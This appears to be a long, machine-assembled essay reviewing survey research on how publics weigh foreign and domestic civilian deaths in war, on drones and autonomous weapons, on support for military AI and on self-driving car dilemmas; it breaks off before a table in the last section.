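In a 2015 survey by Sagan and Valentino, summarised in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a representative sample of Americans read about a war with Iran. They chose between continuing a ground invasion that would kill an estimated 20,000 US soldiers and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill an estimated 100,000 civilians. Most respondents (56%) chose the bomb. When another group read that conventional bombing would kill the same number of civilians, 67% preferred it to the invasion.

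A majority thus accepted five Iranian civilian deaths for each American soldier saved. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) note in *Too brutal for war* that Sagan and Valentino also found majority support when the toll was 2 million, or 100 deaths for each soldier saved. The researchers chose both ratios. If a majority still approves after a twentyfold increase in deaths, many respondents are paying little attention to the number.

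The number of American deaths had more influence in an experiment that Sagan and Valentino ran in August 2014 and described for OpenGlobalRights. In the scenario, the United States had found a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. It could destroy the laboratory with artillery, which would kill 200 civilians but put no US troops at risk, or with a house-to-house assault, which would spare the civilians but cost American lives. When the assault would kill 50 soldiers, nearly three-quarters of respondents preferred the artillery. When it would kill 5, they split almost evenly, with 50.5% for the assault. *Not Just a War Theory*, which appears to report the same research, puts this more favourably, saying that most Americans would risk soldiers' lives to avert a larger number of foreign civilian deaths. That is true, but about half of the respondents would not do so even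 to save 40 civilians for each soldier lost.

Critics soon attacked the Iran study. In Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Americans "Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians"?* (2019), a blogger who was working on replications of the study answered no and said that Sagan and Valentino had got it wrong. Carpenter and Montgomery, who think the norm against targeting civilians is strong, raised another objection in an article with Nylen. Its subtitle, *How Survey Experiments Prime Americans for War Crimes*, suggests that such surveys may create some of the support for killing civilians that they measure. Allison and colleagues cite this article and Carpenter and Montgomery's earlier one as evidence that mentioning the law can change how much people support a strike.

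Dill and Schubiger raise the related problem that a respondent who can only choose between saving soldiers and sparing civilians cannot show how much either matters compared with anything else. Offering more options seems to change people's answers. When Allison and colleagues let Americans compare several kinds of weapon, respondents chose a nuclear strike over a randomly selected alternative only 32.7% of the time. However, their scenario involved China and Russia, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a strike would not have saved American soldiers.

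These objections weaken the claim that most Americans would approve of bombing a city in a real war, where they would also hear from lawyers, generals and opponents. They are less of a problem for the finding that many people will accept the deaths of a large number of foreign civilians to save a smaller number of their own soldiers, since the Afghan experiment and the Esor survey also support it. But neither side of the dispute can settle whether nationality matters, because nobody in the Iran study had to decide whether to bomb a city full of Americans.

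### Other countries

Some scholars suspected that Americans were unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons and target civilians. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel (*Kettles of Hawks*, 2022). Israelis were the most willing to do both, the French and Americans were about equal, and the British were the least willing. In all four countries, a majority or nearly a majority supported using nuclear weapons when they were more effective than conventional ones, and support fell as expected civilian deaths rose.

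Respondents who preferred compatriots to foreign civilians were more hawkish, as were those who favoured retribution. The researchers measured each respondent's preference for compatriots and used it to explain differences between people in the same country. They could not assign this preference at random, so it may be correlated with other causes of hawkishness, such as trust in the armed forces. The results also do not show how a respondent would react if the victims were compatriots instead of foreigners.

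In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) looked more closely at how people in the United States, Britain and Israel choose between protecting their own soldiers and protecting foreign civilians. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to protect their own troops at the civilians' expense. They were also more nationalistic on average and less likely to think that their soldiers had consented to the risk. Both differences help explain the result, so part of what looks like national loyalty may be concern for soldiers who had no choice.

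### Changing only the victims' nationality

The cleanest test changes only the civilians' nationality and keeps the attack, the target and the number of dead the same. Sagan and Valentino did this in *Weighing Lives in War*, a survey experiment about a fictional US operation in Afghanistan. Americans were significantly more willing to accept the incidental deaths of foreign civilians than of American civilians when the military wanted to destroy an important target. They were also less willing to risk US soldiers to protect foreign civilians than to protect American ones.

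All the victims are civilians, so the special position of soldiers cannot explain this gap. It is less clear whom respondents pictured. An American civilian near a Taliban target is probably an aid worker, a contractor or a hostage, while an Afghan civilian probably lives there. This difference could widen or narrow the gap, because an aid worker seems especially innocent but has also chosen to go to a war zone.

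The same study also found that Americans were more willing to accept the deaths of Afghan civilians than those of civilians from a neutral country such as India. Both groups are foreign, so citizenship alone does not explain the difference. Respondents may have associated Afghans with the enemy, even though the Taliban's victims were largely Afghans too, or worried that killing Indians would cause a diplomatic crisis. In the 2014 experiments, which varied the politics of Afghan villagers but not their nationality, respondents were likewise more willing to choose a deadlier strike when the villagers supported the Taliban than when they opposed it.

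Other comparisons between groups of foreigners have found no difference in how much civilian deaths reduce support for war. Johns and Davies cite a study by Gelpi and colleagues in which American support fell by the same amount whether the victims were North or South Koreans, although North Korea is an enemy and South Korea an ally. In their own first experiment, Johns and Davies described an air strike on a hostile state and varied its main religion and the number of civilian deaths. British and especially American respondents were more willing to attack a Muslim country than a Christian one. But additional civilian deaths reduced support by about as much for either country, so prejudice seems to have affected people's willingness to attack but not how much they minded the deaths.

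Allison and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for two rival powers. In January 2023, they asked 1,046 Americans to judge strikes on a munitions factory in a conflict pitting Japan against China and Russia. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, which varied in weapon, country attacked, chance of success (65% or 95%) and whether the attack would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Going from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval by 0.57 on a five-point scale. Approval differed by 0.03 between strikes on Chinese and Russian factories, which was not statistically significant.

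Respondents even gave up some military effectiveness to save lives. They were 23 points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a moderate chance of success than one with massive deaths and a high chance. However, the wording did not identify the dead as civilians, and workers in a munitions factory may have seemed closer to combatants than villagers would. No Americans were among the potential victims, and both countries were adversaries. The study shows that Americans care about the deaths of foreigners, but not whether they would care more about compatriots.

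No published experiment appears to have varied only the nationality of civilians harmed by an AI system. Allison and colleagues leave autonomous weapons to future research and mention AI targeting as one technology their approach could apply to. Researchers could run a simple experiment that describes a strike killing 20 civilians and randomly varies whether the victims are American, Afghan or Indian and whether an officer or an AI system picked the target. The key result would be whether people's tolerance differed more or less by nationality when the AI system picked the target. The assumption that people tolerate AI risks to foreigners more than AI risks to compatriots may well be right, but it is untested and rests on an analogy with conventional attacks.

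### When the dead would be one's own people

A study from Ukraine shows why people can react weakly to a large number of deaths even when they care about the victims. For *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) surveyed 2,580 people in person across unoccupied Ukraine between December 2024 and January 2025. Respondents chose between strategies that differed in civilian and military deaths, the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, the territory Ukraine would give up and the political outcome. All the deaths would be Ukrainian.

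A Russian-controlled government in Kyiv made a strategy about 31 points less likely to be chosen. Recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian made it about 12 points less likely, down from 20 in July 2022. When the strategies differed in territory or political outcome, the effects of deaths and nuclear risk were all below 6 points. Half the sample saw higher military death tolls, of up to 160,000 instead of 24,000, but the effect of the highest toll was not detectably different. About three-quarters of respondents rejected a Russian-controlled government whenever they had the chance, whatever the consequences of resisting.

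A much better explanation for these effects than a low regard for Ukrainian lives is that most Ukrainians would not accept Russian rule, whatever losses the survey described. When two strategies led to the same territorial and political outcome, respondents did try to reduce the losses. They cared about the deaths, but the stakes of the war usually mattered more to them.

The comparison with the American studies has limits. Civilian deaths in the Ukrainian survey rose only fourfold, from 6,000 to 24,000, while in Esor they rose a thousandfold. Ukrainians were also deciding about a real war for their own independence and might be among the dead, while Americans who read about Esor had much less at stake. Even so, the Ukrainian result makes it hard to infer indifference to foreigners from a small casualty effect alone. That inference requires a comparison with compatriots in the same war.

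### Which of the four publics fits best

The tribal account best fits the evidence on nationality. It is the only one of the four that clearly predicts that people will weigh the deaths of American and foreign civilians near the same target differently, and *Weighing Lives in War* found that they do. Americans who viewed their own country more favourably compared with others were also more willing to accept foreign deaths. Race may work in a similar way. Hua and Jamieson (2022), in *Whose lives matter?*, found that people opposed conflict more when they saw the casualties as members of their own racial group.

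These respondents gave foreign deaths less weight than the deaths of compatriots, but they still cared about them more than a purely tribal public would. In the Esor attack task, civilian deaths outweighed even a crucial contribution to victory. Johns and Davies found that civilian deaths reduced support in both Britain and the United States, whatever the victims' religion.

Strategic reasoning could explain part of that concern, because civilian deaths can turn allies and local people against a war. It could also explain why Americans protect Indians more than Afghans. But people who reason strategically should also tolerate more deaths when an attack achieves more, and the evidence for that is mixed. Dill and Schubiger found no such pattern, nor did Johns and Davies in an experiment on air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme. Sagan and Valentino did find one. Support for a strike that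 would kill 200 villagers instead of 20 fell by more than 20 points, to 44%, when a meeting of Taliban leaders was unimportant to the war. The results may differ because Sagan and Valentino's respondents compared two strikes on the same target, which made it clear what the extra deaths would achieve.

The results on intent also conflict, and they matter most for the legal and moral accounts. In Roblin's six survey experiments, as Inkstick reports, support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. In Sagan and Valentino's 2014 research, nearly two in three Americans preferred a strike that would kill 500 villagers and double the chance of destroying a chemical weapons plant. Support did not drop when the strike deliberately targeted the villagers' homes. Perhaps intent affects how people feel about an attack without changing their choice when the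 military gain is large. This result is harder to explain on the legal account, because the law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians most clearly of all. The law also gives no reason to protect an American civilian more than an Afghan one in the same village.

Some Americans may oppose strikes because they want the United States to stay out of foreign conflicts, rather than out of concern for the victims. OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don't support airstrikes that kill civilians* reports that opponents of such strikes score high on isolationism, the view that Americans should not concern themselves with problems in other parts of the world.

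The best explanation is probably that people morally object to killing civilians but apply this objection more strongly to compatriots. Roblin's moral public would fit this explanation if its intuitions favoured its own side, but it would then lose the impartiality that distinguishes it from the tribal public. In *Weighing Lives in War*, many Americans recognised that valuing compatriots far above foreigners is morally problematic but did so anyway. Asking them whether all lives count equally would therefore be a poor way to predict which strikes they would accept.

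## Drones and autonomous weapons when soldiers are out of danger

If people mind the deaths of their own soldiers more than the deaths of foreigners, a weapon that spares the soldiers should make war easier to support, even when it leaves foreign civilians in danger. *Explaining Divergent Attitudes Toward Lethal Drone Strikes* (Ceccoli and Bing, 2015) opens with a question from the writer Michael Ignatieff, who asked whether citizens would restrain the violence done in their name if "they and their sons and daughters are spared the hazards of combat". Peter Singer, a writer on military technology (not the philosopher), has the same worry about politicians. In a passage quoted by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, Singer says the strongest appeal of unmanned systems is that nobody's son or daughter has to go into danger, but that politicians then also avoid the political consequences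 of sending condolence letters.

The worry is that drones lead people to support strikes they would reject if soldiers had to risk their lives. If people merely prefer drones for strikes they would support anyway, drones save soldiers without making war more popular. Researchers cannot distinguish these two possibilities with an ordinary approval poll.

### Why sparing soldiers might lead to more war

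In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Marcus Schulzke credit drones with two advantages. *Selectivity* is the ability to find and hit a particular person, vehicle or building with little harm to anyone nearby. *Pilot invulnerability* is the ability to attack without endangering one's own personnel. With older weapons, armies usually had to trade one for the other. A mortar is more selective than field artillery, but its shorter range brings the crew closer to enemy fire, and a pilot who flies low to aim better is easier to shoot down. A drone can circle for hours while its pilot sits thousands of miles away, so shooting it down does not kill the pilot.

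In the strategic account, support for a war is pV − cL, where p is the chance of success, V is the value of success, c is the weight given to each death, and L is the number of the country's own soldiers who die. With drones, L is zero, so support depends only on pV. A public that reasons this way would back any strike with even a small chance of achieving something, unless it expected other drawbacks.

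Leaders face a similar calculation. Walsh and Schulzke use the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide something worth 1 and compare each possible settlement with what they expect from fighting. Suppose the attacker would win with probability p, and a war would cost the attacker a and the opponent b. The attacker accepts any share above p − a. The opponent accepts any settlement that gives the attacker less than p + b. The range of settlements that both prefer to war is therefore

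(p + b) − (p − a) = a + b

With invented values of 0.15 for a and 0.10 for b, the range is 0.25 wide. If drones cut the attacker's losses (a) to 0.03, the range shrinks to 0.13, and negotiators have less room to reach a deal. However, selective weapons also do more damage to the opponent, and if that raised b to 0.22, the range would be 0.25 again. Walsh and Schulzke think drones could still encourage more and longer conflicts. Drones reduce the attacker's losses most against militant groups that can neither shoot them down nor easily hit back in other ways.

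### Do drones make people readier to attack?

Walsh and Schulzke tested how drones affect public support for the use of force in a series of survey experiments on Americans, run through the polling company YouGov. They describe the effects as important but nuanced. Earlier research generally found that people support an attack more when the weapon rules out military casualties.

McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, argue that this research may overstate the effect. Suppose one group reads that the United States will attack a terrorist camp with drones, and another reads that it will send ground troops. Respondents may wonder why the president chose that method. Leaders may prefer drones where ground troops would be in particular danger, so the word "drone" can suggest a stronger enemy, which people may be more willing to attack. This is another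 case of masking, since the wording changes what respondents believe about the enemy as well as about the risk to soldiers.

McDonald and Walsh therefore repeated and extended Walsh and Schulzke's design in three experiments. They added an explanation that led respondents to believe the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used, so the choice was not a clue to the enemy's strength. With this explanation, support for the attack did not differ between drones and ground troops.

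This is a serious problem for the argument, especially since Walsh had helped to design the original experiments. But soldiers' deaths had the largest effect on the choice of strategy in Dill and Schubiger's Esor survey, so the finding does not mean that Americans are indifferent to them. Respondents to that survey saw figures of up to 200,000 deaths, while people asked about a single raid may imagine only a few. Ground troops can also take prisoners and look at people up close before shooting. Respondents who value this may dislike drones enough to cancel out the benefit of keeping soldiers safe.

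In November 2015, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed 2,148 Americans to compare support for drones and crewed aircraft. They reported the results in *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Respondents read short scenarios that described a high or low level of some risk, and could choose a drone, a crewed aircraft, either or neither.

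Danger to the American air crew had by far the largest effect on which aircraft people chose. When the enemy had strong air defences, 58% chose the drone, but when it had none, only 23% did. The share who wanted no strike did not change significantly.

Schneider and Macdonald also varied the importance of the target. When the operation had little value for national security, respondents tended to reject strikes by both drones and crewed aircraft. A public that weighed only the target's value against the risk to pilots should have accepted drone strikes even on minor targets. Respondents may have been considering expense or retaliation, but the pilot's safety was evidently not enough to persuade them.

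Schneider and Macdonald estimate that the preference for drones might raise approval of air strikes by only 10–15 percent. Macdonald expects policymakers to gain only slightly more support from drones, especially against weak opponents. This makes sense because such opponents seldom threaten an aircraft's crew. The 10–15 percent estimate is somewhat uncertain because every respondent could choose a drone. To measure what drones add, researchers would have to remove the drone option for a random half of the sample and see how many of those people preferred no strike.

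When credible reports placed foreign civilians near the target, more respondents preferred a crewed aircraft (25%) than a drone (16%), which happened in none of the other nine scenarios. Respondents were also twice as likely to reject both as when no civilians were nearby. Schneider and Macdonald suggest that people think drones are either less accurate or more likely to take risky shots. The second explanation fits respondents' other answers better, because 60% believed that drones were both more precise than crewed aircraft and more likely to launch strikes. Half also believed, wrongly, that drones had different rules of engagement. However, the scenario mentioned no danger to the pilot, so these respondents did not have to risk an American life to protect the civilians.

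Other surveys suggest that drones have political effects that a question about a single strike doesn't measure. In *Presidential use of diversionary drone force and public support*, Boddery and Klein surveyed 1,198 Americans and found that a successful drone strike raised approval of the president despite a poor economy, and by much more than traditional uses of force did. A president in trouble at home could therefore have a reason to order a strike, though without being able to count on its success.

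Drones may also make it easier not to retaliate. In another survey, CNAS asked Americans how they would respond if an adversary shot down one of their country's aircraft. If it was crewed, 64% were willing to shoot down an adversary's aircraft in response, compared with 23% if it was a drone. But in disputed territory, 72% would support shooting down an adversary's drone, compared with 45% for a crewed plane. Removing the pilot thus makes the first shot easier to support but reduces the pressure to retaliate. Bargaining models and approval polls both tend to leave this out.

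### Poll wording and international approval

Ordinary polls made drones look more popular than these experiments suggest. In February 2013, 75% of respondents to a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll approved of military drone attacks on targets that posed a "threat to the United States". A Pew poll that month, which mentioned "extremists" in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, found 56% approval. Both questions described only the targets, so the polls mainly measured tolerance for harm to people already presented as dangerous.

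Sarah Kreps tested how much wording matters by giving each respondent one of nine versions of a question, which varied two features in three ways each. She concedes in Good Authority, a political science site, that there is some truth in the idea that Americans love drone strikes. But support fell below half after evidence of errors and civilian casualties, and the risk to American soldiers cannot explain that drop because the drone's pilot was equally safe in every version.

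Lushenko (2022), in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes*, asked about legitimacy instead of support. His March 2021 survey experiment varied the purpose of the strikes and who set the limits on civilian harm. The strikes were either *tactical*, to help troops in a declared war zone, or *strategic*, to kill terrorist leaders in places such as Pakistan where no war had been declared. The attacking country either set its own limits or accepted limits from other countries.

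Respondents saw strikes as more legitimate when the country carrying them out was, or at least appeared to be, under outside limits. When a country accepted such limits and used drones tactically, respondents could clear it of moral blame for civilian deaths. Modern War Institute's *In the Eye of the Beholder* explains that Americans seem to treat deaths from these strikes as a side effect rather than as intended. Outside limits may protect civilians, but if the limits fail, the public may be more forgiving.

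Lushenko also tested three common explanations of legitimacy: the courage of soldiers, their safety and the protection of civilians. None of them alone accounted for people's judgements. Women were more likely than men to consider drone strikes legitimate, which he links to concern for the safety of US soldiers. Yet in Schneider and Macdonald's survey, 27% of women and 17% of men rejected air strikes by either kind of aircraft. The difference between these findings is a reason not to treat legitimacy as a synonym for support, since someone can think that a strike breaks no moral rule and still not want it.

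Lushenko and co-authors also surveyed 1,800 people in France and the United States. Respondents in both countries supported strikes more when the strikes had international approval and seemed to comply with international law. France had sought UN backing before using drones abroad, while the United States had acted alone. French respondents considered any unilateral strike less legitimate, including one by France, while Americans considered unilateral strikes by their own country more legitimate. The attacker's nationality can therefore affect tolerance even when the victims are the same.

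### When the machine chooses the target

In all of these studies, a human decided whom the drone would attack. A fully autonomous weapon chooses its targets itself, but it keeps soldiers no safer than a remote-controlled drone does. Comparing the two therefore shows how people react to a machine making that choice when the danger to their own side stays the same.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, compared remote-controlled and autonomous drones in a study of 999 Americans. In their scenario, the United States has joined a UN-mandated force against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria, and the commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. A human pilot chooses the remote-controlled drone's target, while a computer program chooses the autonomous drone's. Both drones keep the UN troops out of danger, but may kill villagers by mistake.

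With no further information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. Other groups also read how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents in earlier operations:

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Approximate share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.01 | 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 10.24 | 61% |
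| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 1.24 (not significant) | 66% |

The last three shares follow from the odds ratios. Odds are the share who prefer something divided by the share who don't, so 7% gives odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93 = 0.075. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.01 gives odds of 0.151, which convert back to a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or 13%.

A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to raise support for the autonomous drone from a tiny minority to a majority. When Rosendorf and colleagues asked 300 other Americans to guess the risk of misidentification, the average was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Much of the initial aversion seems to reflect this belief that machines make more mistakes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer a human pilot, and about a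 third of respondents preferred the human even when the machine was much more accurate.

Since this was a forced choice, a preference of 61% for the autonomous drone does not mean that 61% would approve of its use.

One of the groups with equal risks also read that military officers had a duty to minimise errors and would be held to account if the strike unlawfully killed civilians. This did not make the autonomous drone more popular. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility, but people who thought so were no less likely to choose the autonomous drone.

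Concern for human dignity had a limited effect on whether people chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues measured this concern a month later with questions such as whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans. People who scored higher were less willing to choose the drone, but many still chose it when it was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical than killing by a human pilot, while 71% saw no difference in dignity.

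Respondents' interest in accuracy fits both the moral and the legal accounts, since the likely victims were Nigerian villagers. A strategic public might also care about accuracy, because an inaccurate missile can miss the insurgents. In the survey of 1,037 people, those who thought the autonomous drone more likely to achieve its mission were indeed more willing to choose it.

A 2026 follow-up experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested whether the results depended on the country or on the enemy being a terrorist group. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises the experiment, which covered the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese respondents supported autonomous weapons more overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist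 group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

The experiment varied who the enemy was but not who the victims would be. Civilians near a terrorist camp and civilians near an army base can both be foreigners, so we can't tell from the result whether people would demand greater accuracy from a machine if its mistakes killed compatriots. Real systems can put compatriots or allies at risk. The highly automated Patriot missile defence system, which Rosendorf and colleagues mention, has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. An experiment with friendly pilots as the potential victims would show whether people are as forgiving of a known error rate when their own side bears the risk.

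### Who gets the blame

Autonomy can also protect soldiers from blame. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. When a mistake killed civilians, respondents blamed the drone's operator less if the drone had more autonomy. This is partly reasonable, since an operator who makes fewer decisions is responsible for less.

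It is less clear what happens to the rest of the blame. It could shift to the commander who sent the weapon, the company that built it or the politicians who bought it, or it could disappear. A government might suffer less political damage for killing the same number of civilians if the blame disappears, but more if voters transfer it to the government. Zwald and colleagues' finding about operators is compatible with both outcomes. Lushenko's results make the first seem possible because people excused a whole country, although they did so because of outside limits rather than a machine.

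Zwald and colleagues also found that people placed less interpersonal trust, the kind they would have in another person, in more autonomous systems. Their trust in the systems' reliability hardly changed, which seems to conflict with the finding that Americans expect autonomous drones to misidentify more targets. One possible reason is that Rosendorf's respondents judged the two drones side by side, which may have encouraged them to look for a difference.

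### Support for six military uses of AI

Most military AI does not choose and kill a target on its own. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey that the polling company Ipsos conducted for the researchers, starting in January 2026, of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The overall figures below are simple averages of the nine national scores.

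| Use of AI | All nine | United States | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.27 | 5.22 | Finland, 5.04 | China, 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 5.15 | 5.15 | UK, 4.94 | China, 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 5.10 | 4.99 | UK, 4.71 | China, 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for future air strikes | 5.05 | 4.85 | UK, 4.67 | China, 5.41 |
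| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.92 | 4.83 | UK, 4.45 | China, 5.40 |
| Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention | 4.51 | 4.31 | UK, 3.89 | Taiwan, 5.06 |

Of the 54 national scores, only the British score for the fully autonomous system falls below the scale's midpoint of 4. That system was still the least popular use in every country. Comparisons between countries are only approximate, because people in different places may use such scales differently.

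Support for using AI to find air strike targets was almost as high as for jamming enemy communications, even though a targeting mistake is more likely to kill civilians. The question mentioned neither civilians nor errors, and respondents may have assumed that an officer would check the list of targets. Fieldwork ended on 2 March 2026, only days after the United States began air strikes on Iran, so the survey could capture little of the reaction to AI-assisted targeting there or to the strike on a school in Minab.

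The fully autonomous system was also described fairly sympathetically, as a "defence system" whose victims were enemy units. Even so, Americans' answers seem hard to reconcile. They gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, but 4.31 to a machine that does this. Perhaps their tolerance for autonomy depended on who they thought would die, and they were thinking of civilians when they read the general principle and of attacking soldiers when they read about the defence system.

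The share of people who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with strong objections to autonomous killing were more likely to leave all six questions unanswered, so the averages may slightly overstate public tolerance.

Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on that seven-point scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness (acceptance of military force). Principled opposition to autonomous killing was not clearly related to support for the six uses as a group, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system.

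People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk, with perceived benefits and the other factors held constant. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. One possible explanation is a security dilemma, in which people who consider AI powerful and dangerous may conclude that their country must not leave it to its rivals. Another is that some people regard AI as important, and so rate both its risks and its usefulness highly. Each person answered the survey only once, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

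A third possible explanation for the surprising result is that the two sets of questions put different people in danger. The risk questions covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity, which are mostly dangers to the respondents themselves or their own society. The military questions were about enemies. Someone could easily fear for their job and still welcome a system that finds enemy supply routes. This can explain only part of the result, however, because threats to humanity would endanger everyone.

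### Accident, foreseen death or intention

In Roblin's six experiments, support for force fell as civilian deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional, a pattern that could help predict how people would judge a machine's mistakes. Inkstick adds that two of the experiments used nationally representative samples, and that respondents remained concerned about civilians when the strike was militarily effective, although effectiveness changed how strongly they reacted. If Roblin is right, the public will care less about official assurances of precision than about whether the killing looks deliberate or reckless.

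A death caused by a known error rate is hard to place in these categories. Suppose an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target in 5% of strikes, and an air force uses it 200 times. The 5% is an invented figure. In any single strike, a mistake is unlikely and nobody wants it, so it looks like an accident. Over the whole campaign, the air force should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10 mistaken strikes

If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the campaign without one is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than 1 in 25,000. The official who approves the campaign can therefore be practically certain that it will hit the wrong people, but cannot know whom or when. The officer on duty may see such a death as an accident, even though the official who bought the weapon expected some deaths of this kind.

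A human pilot also has an error rate, but few people know what it is. Developers usually test a machine and record how often it fails, which makes its mistakes easier to foresee and harder to excuse as bad luck. People may even say that deaths caused by these mistakes were intentional. Psychologists have found what philosophers call the Knobe effect, after Joshua Knobe: people are more likely to say that someone caused a side effect intentionally when it is harmful than when it is beneficial, even if the person cared equally little about it in both cases.

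However, Rosendorf and colleagues' respondents became slightly more favorable to the autonomous drone when told that it had the same error rate as the human-piloted one, probably because many had expected it to do worse. They could not reject both drones, so their answers may reflect relief that the machine was no worse than the pilot, and may not show whether they regarded the deaths as accidents.

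Researchers could find out by describing the same ten deaths in two ways. One group would read about ten separate errors, and the other would read that officials had expected about ten errors when they approved the weapon. Roblin's results suggest that support would be lower in the second group. Rosendorf and colleagues' results suggest that much of the difference might disappear if respondents also learned that human pilots would have killed twenty.

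## Self-driving car dilemmas: passengers against pedestrians

Unlike a drone operator, the buyer of a self-driving car rides in the machine and shares the danger. The buyer is also sometimes a pedestrian, at risk from other people's cars. Passengers and pedestrians are usually from the same country, so studies of self-driving cars can show how people weigh their own lives against strangers' lives without nationality affecting the results.

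### From the trolley to the car

The trolley problem is a thought experiment that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson later developed. A runaway tram is heading for five people. A bystander can save them by pulling a switch, but the tram will then kill one person on another track. In a variant, the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a fat man in front of it. Many people would pull the switch but not push the man, although one person dies and five survive in both cases. As Goodall explains, philosophers change one detail at a time to find out what people are responding to. For instance, if people who wouldn't push the man would drop him through a trapdoor, the physical contact may have bothered them.

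In the self-driving car version of the trolley problem, the car replaces the trolley and its software replaces the bystander at the switch. In Goodall's example, a child runs into the road near a tunnel and the car can't brake in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill the occupant. The bystander was never in danger, but the person who bought the car may die. The manufacturer also has to decide in advance, sometimes years before the crash, while a human driver would react on instinct.

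A *casualty-minimising car* causes the fewest deaths it can, even if its passenger dies. Researchers usually call this a utilitarian car. A *protective car* saves its passenger no matter how much this harms others.

### Six surveys about a car that might kill its owner

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) report six online surveys with 1,928 participants in total. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid them 25 cents each.

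In the first survey (182 people), 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer for the most moral programming was 85. Respondents were less confident that manufacturers would program cars this way.

The second survey (451 people) varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of people the car could save. Most respondents therefore approved of the sacrifice when it reduced the number of deaths, but did not think that pedestrians as such deserved priority.

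In the third survey (259 people), some respondents imagined themselves in the car with a family member. This made the sacrifice seem less moral, but the average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale. However, the median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice the respondent and the relative was only 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

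In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, based on how moral each way was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and how likely they would be to buy such a car. A car that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but 33 for buying. A car that swerved into one pedestrian to save ten others received many points on all three questions. Both cars sacrifice one life for ten, so respondents' reluctance to buy the first must come mainly from who would die.

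The last two surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues were about regulation. In the fifth (376 people), respondents considered self-sacrifice about equally moral for a human driver and an algorithm, with a median of 70. They were readier to see the law require the sacrifice from algorithms than from drivers, but average agreement stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth (393 people), the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required the car to minimise casualties. More recently, in *The autonomous vehicle dilemma*, Bovesi, Calabretto and colleagues (2025) found that their 353 participants preferred decisions made by humans.

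Respondents gave these answers without having to pay for a car, and the scenarios focused their attention on a kind of crash that most owners will never experience. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the gap between 59 and 21 reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) provides some evidence about moral choices that doesn't come from questionnaires. Participants drove through trolley-like dilemmas in virtual reality and mostly tried to limit the overall damage, although, like the survey respondents, they weren't risking their lives.

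### Why this is a social dilemma

Imagine a town of a million people who all own a car and all walk. Ten times a year, a car with one passenger must either hit ten pedestrians or crash and kill the passenger. Real cars would face such choices far less often, if at all. Protective cars would kill 100 pedestrians a year in this town, and casualty-minimising cars would kill 10 passengers. The table gives one resident's chance of dying this way in a year, per million:

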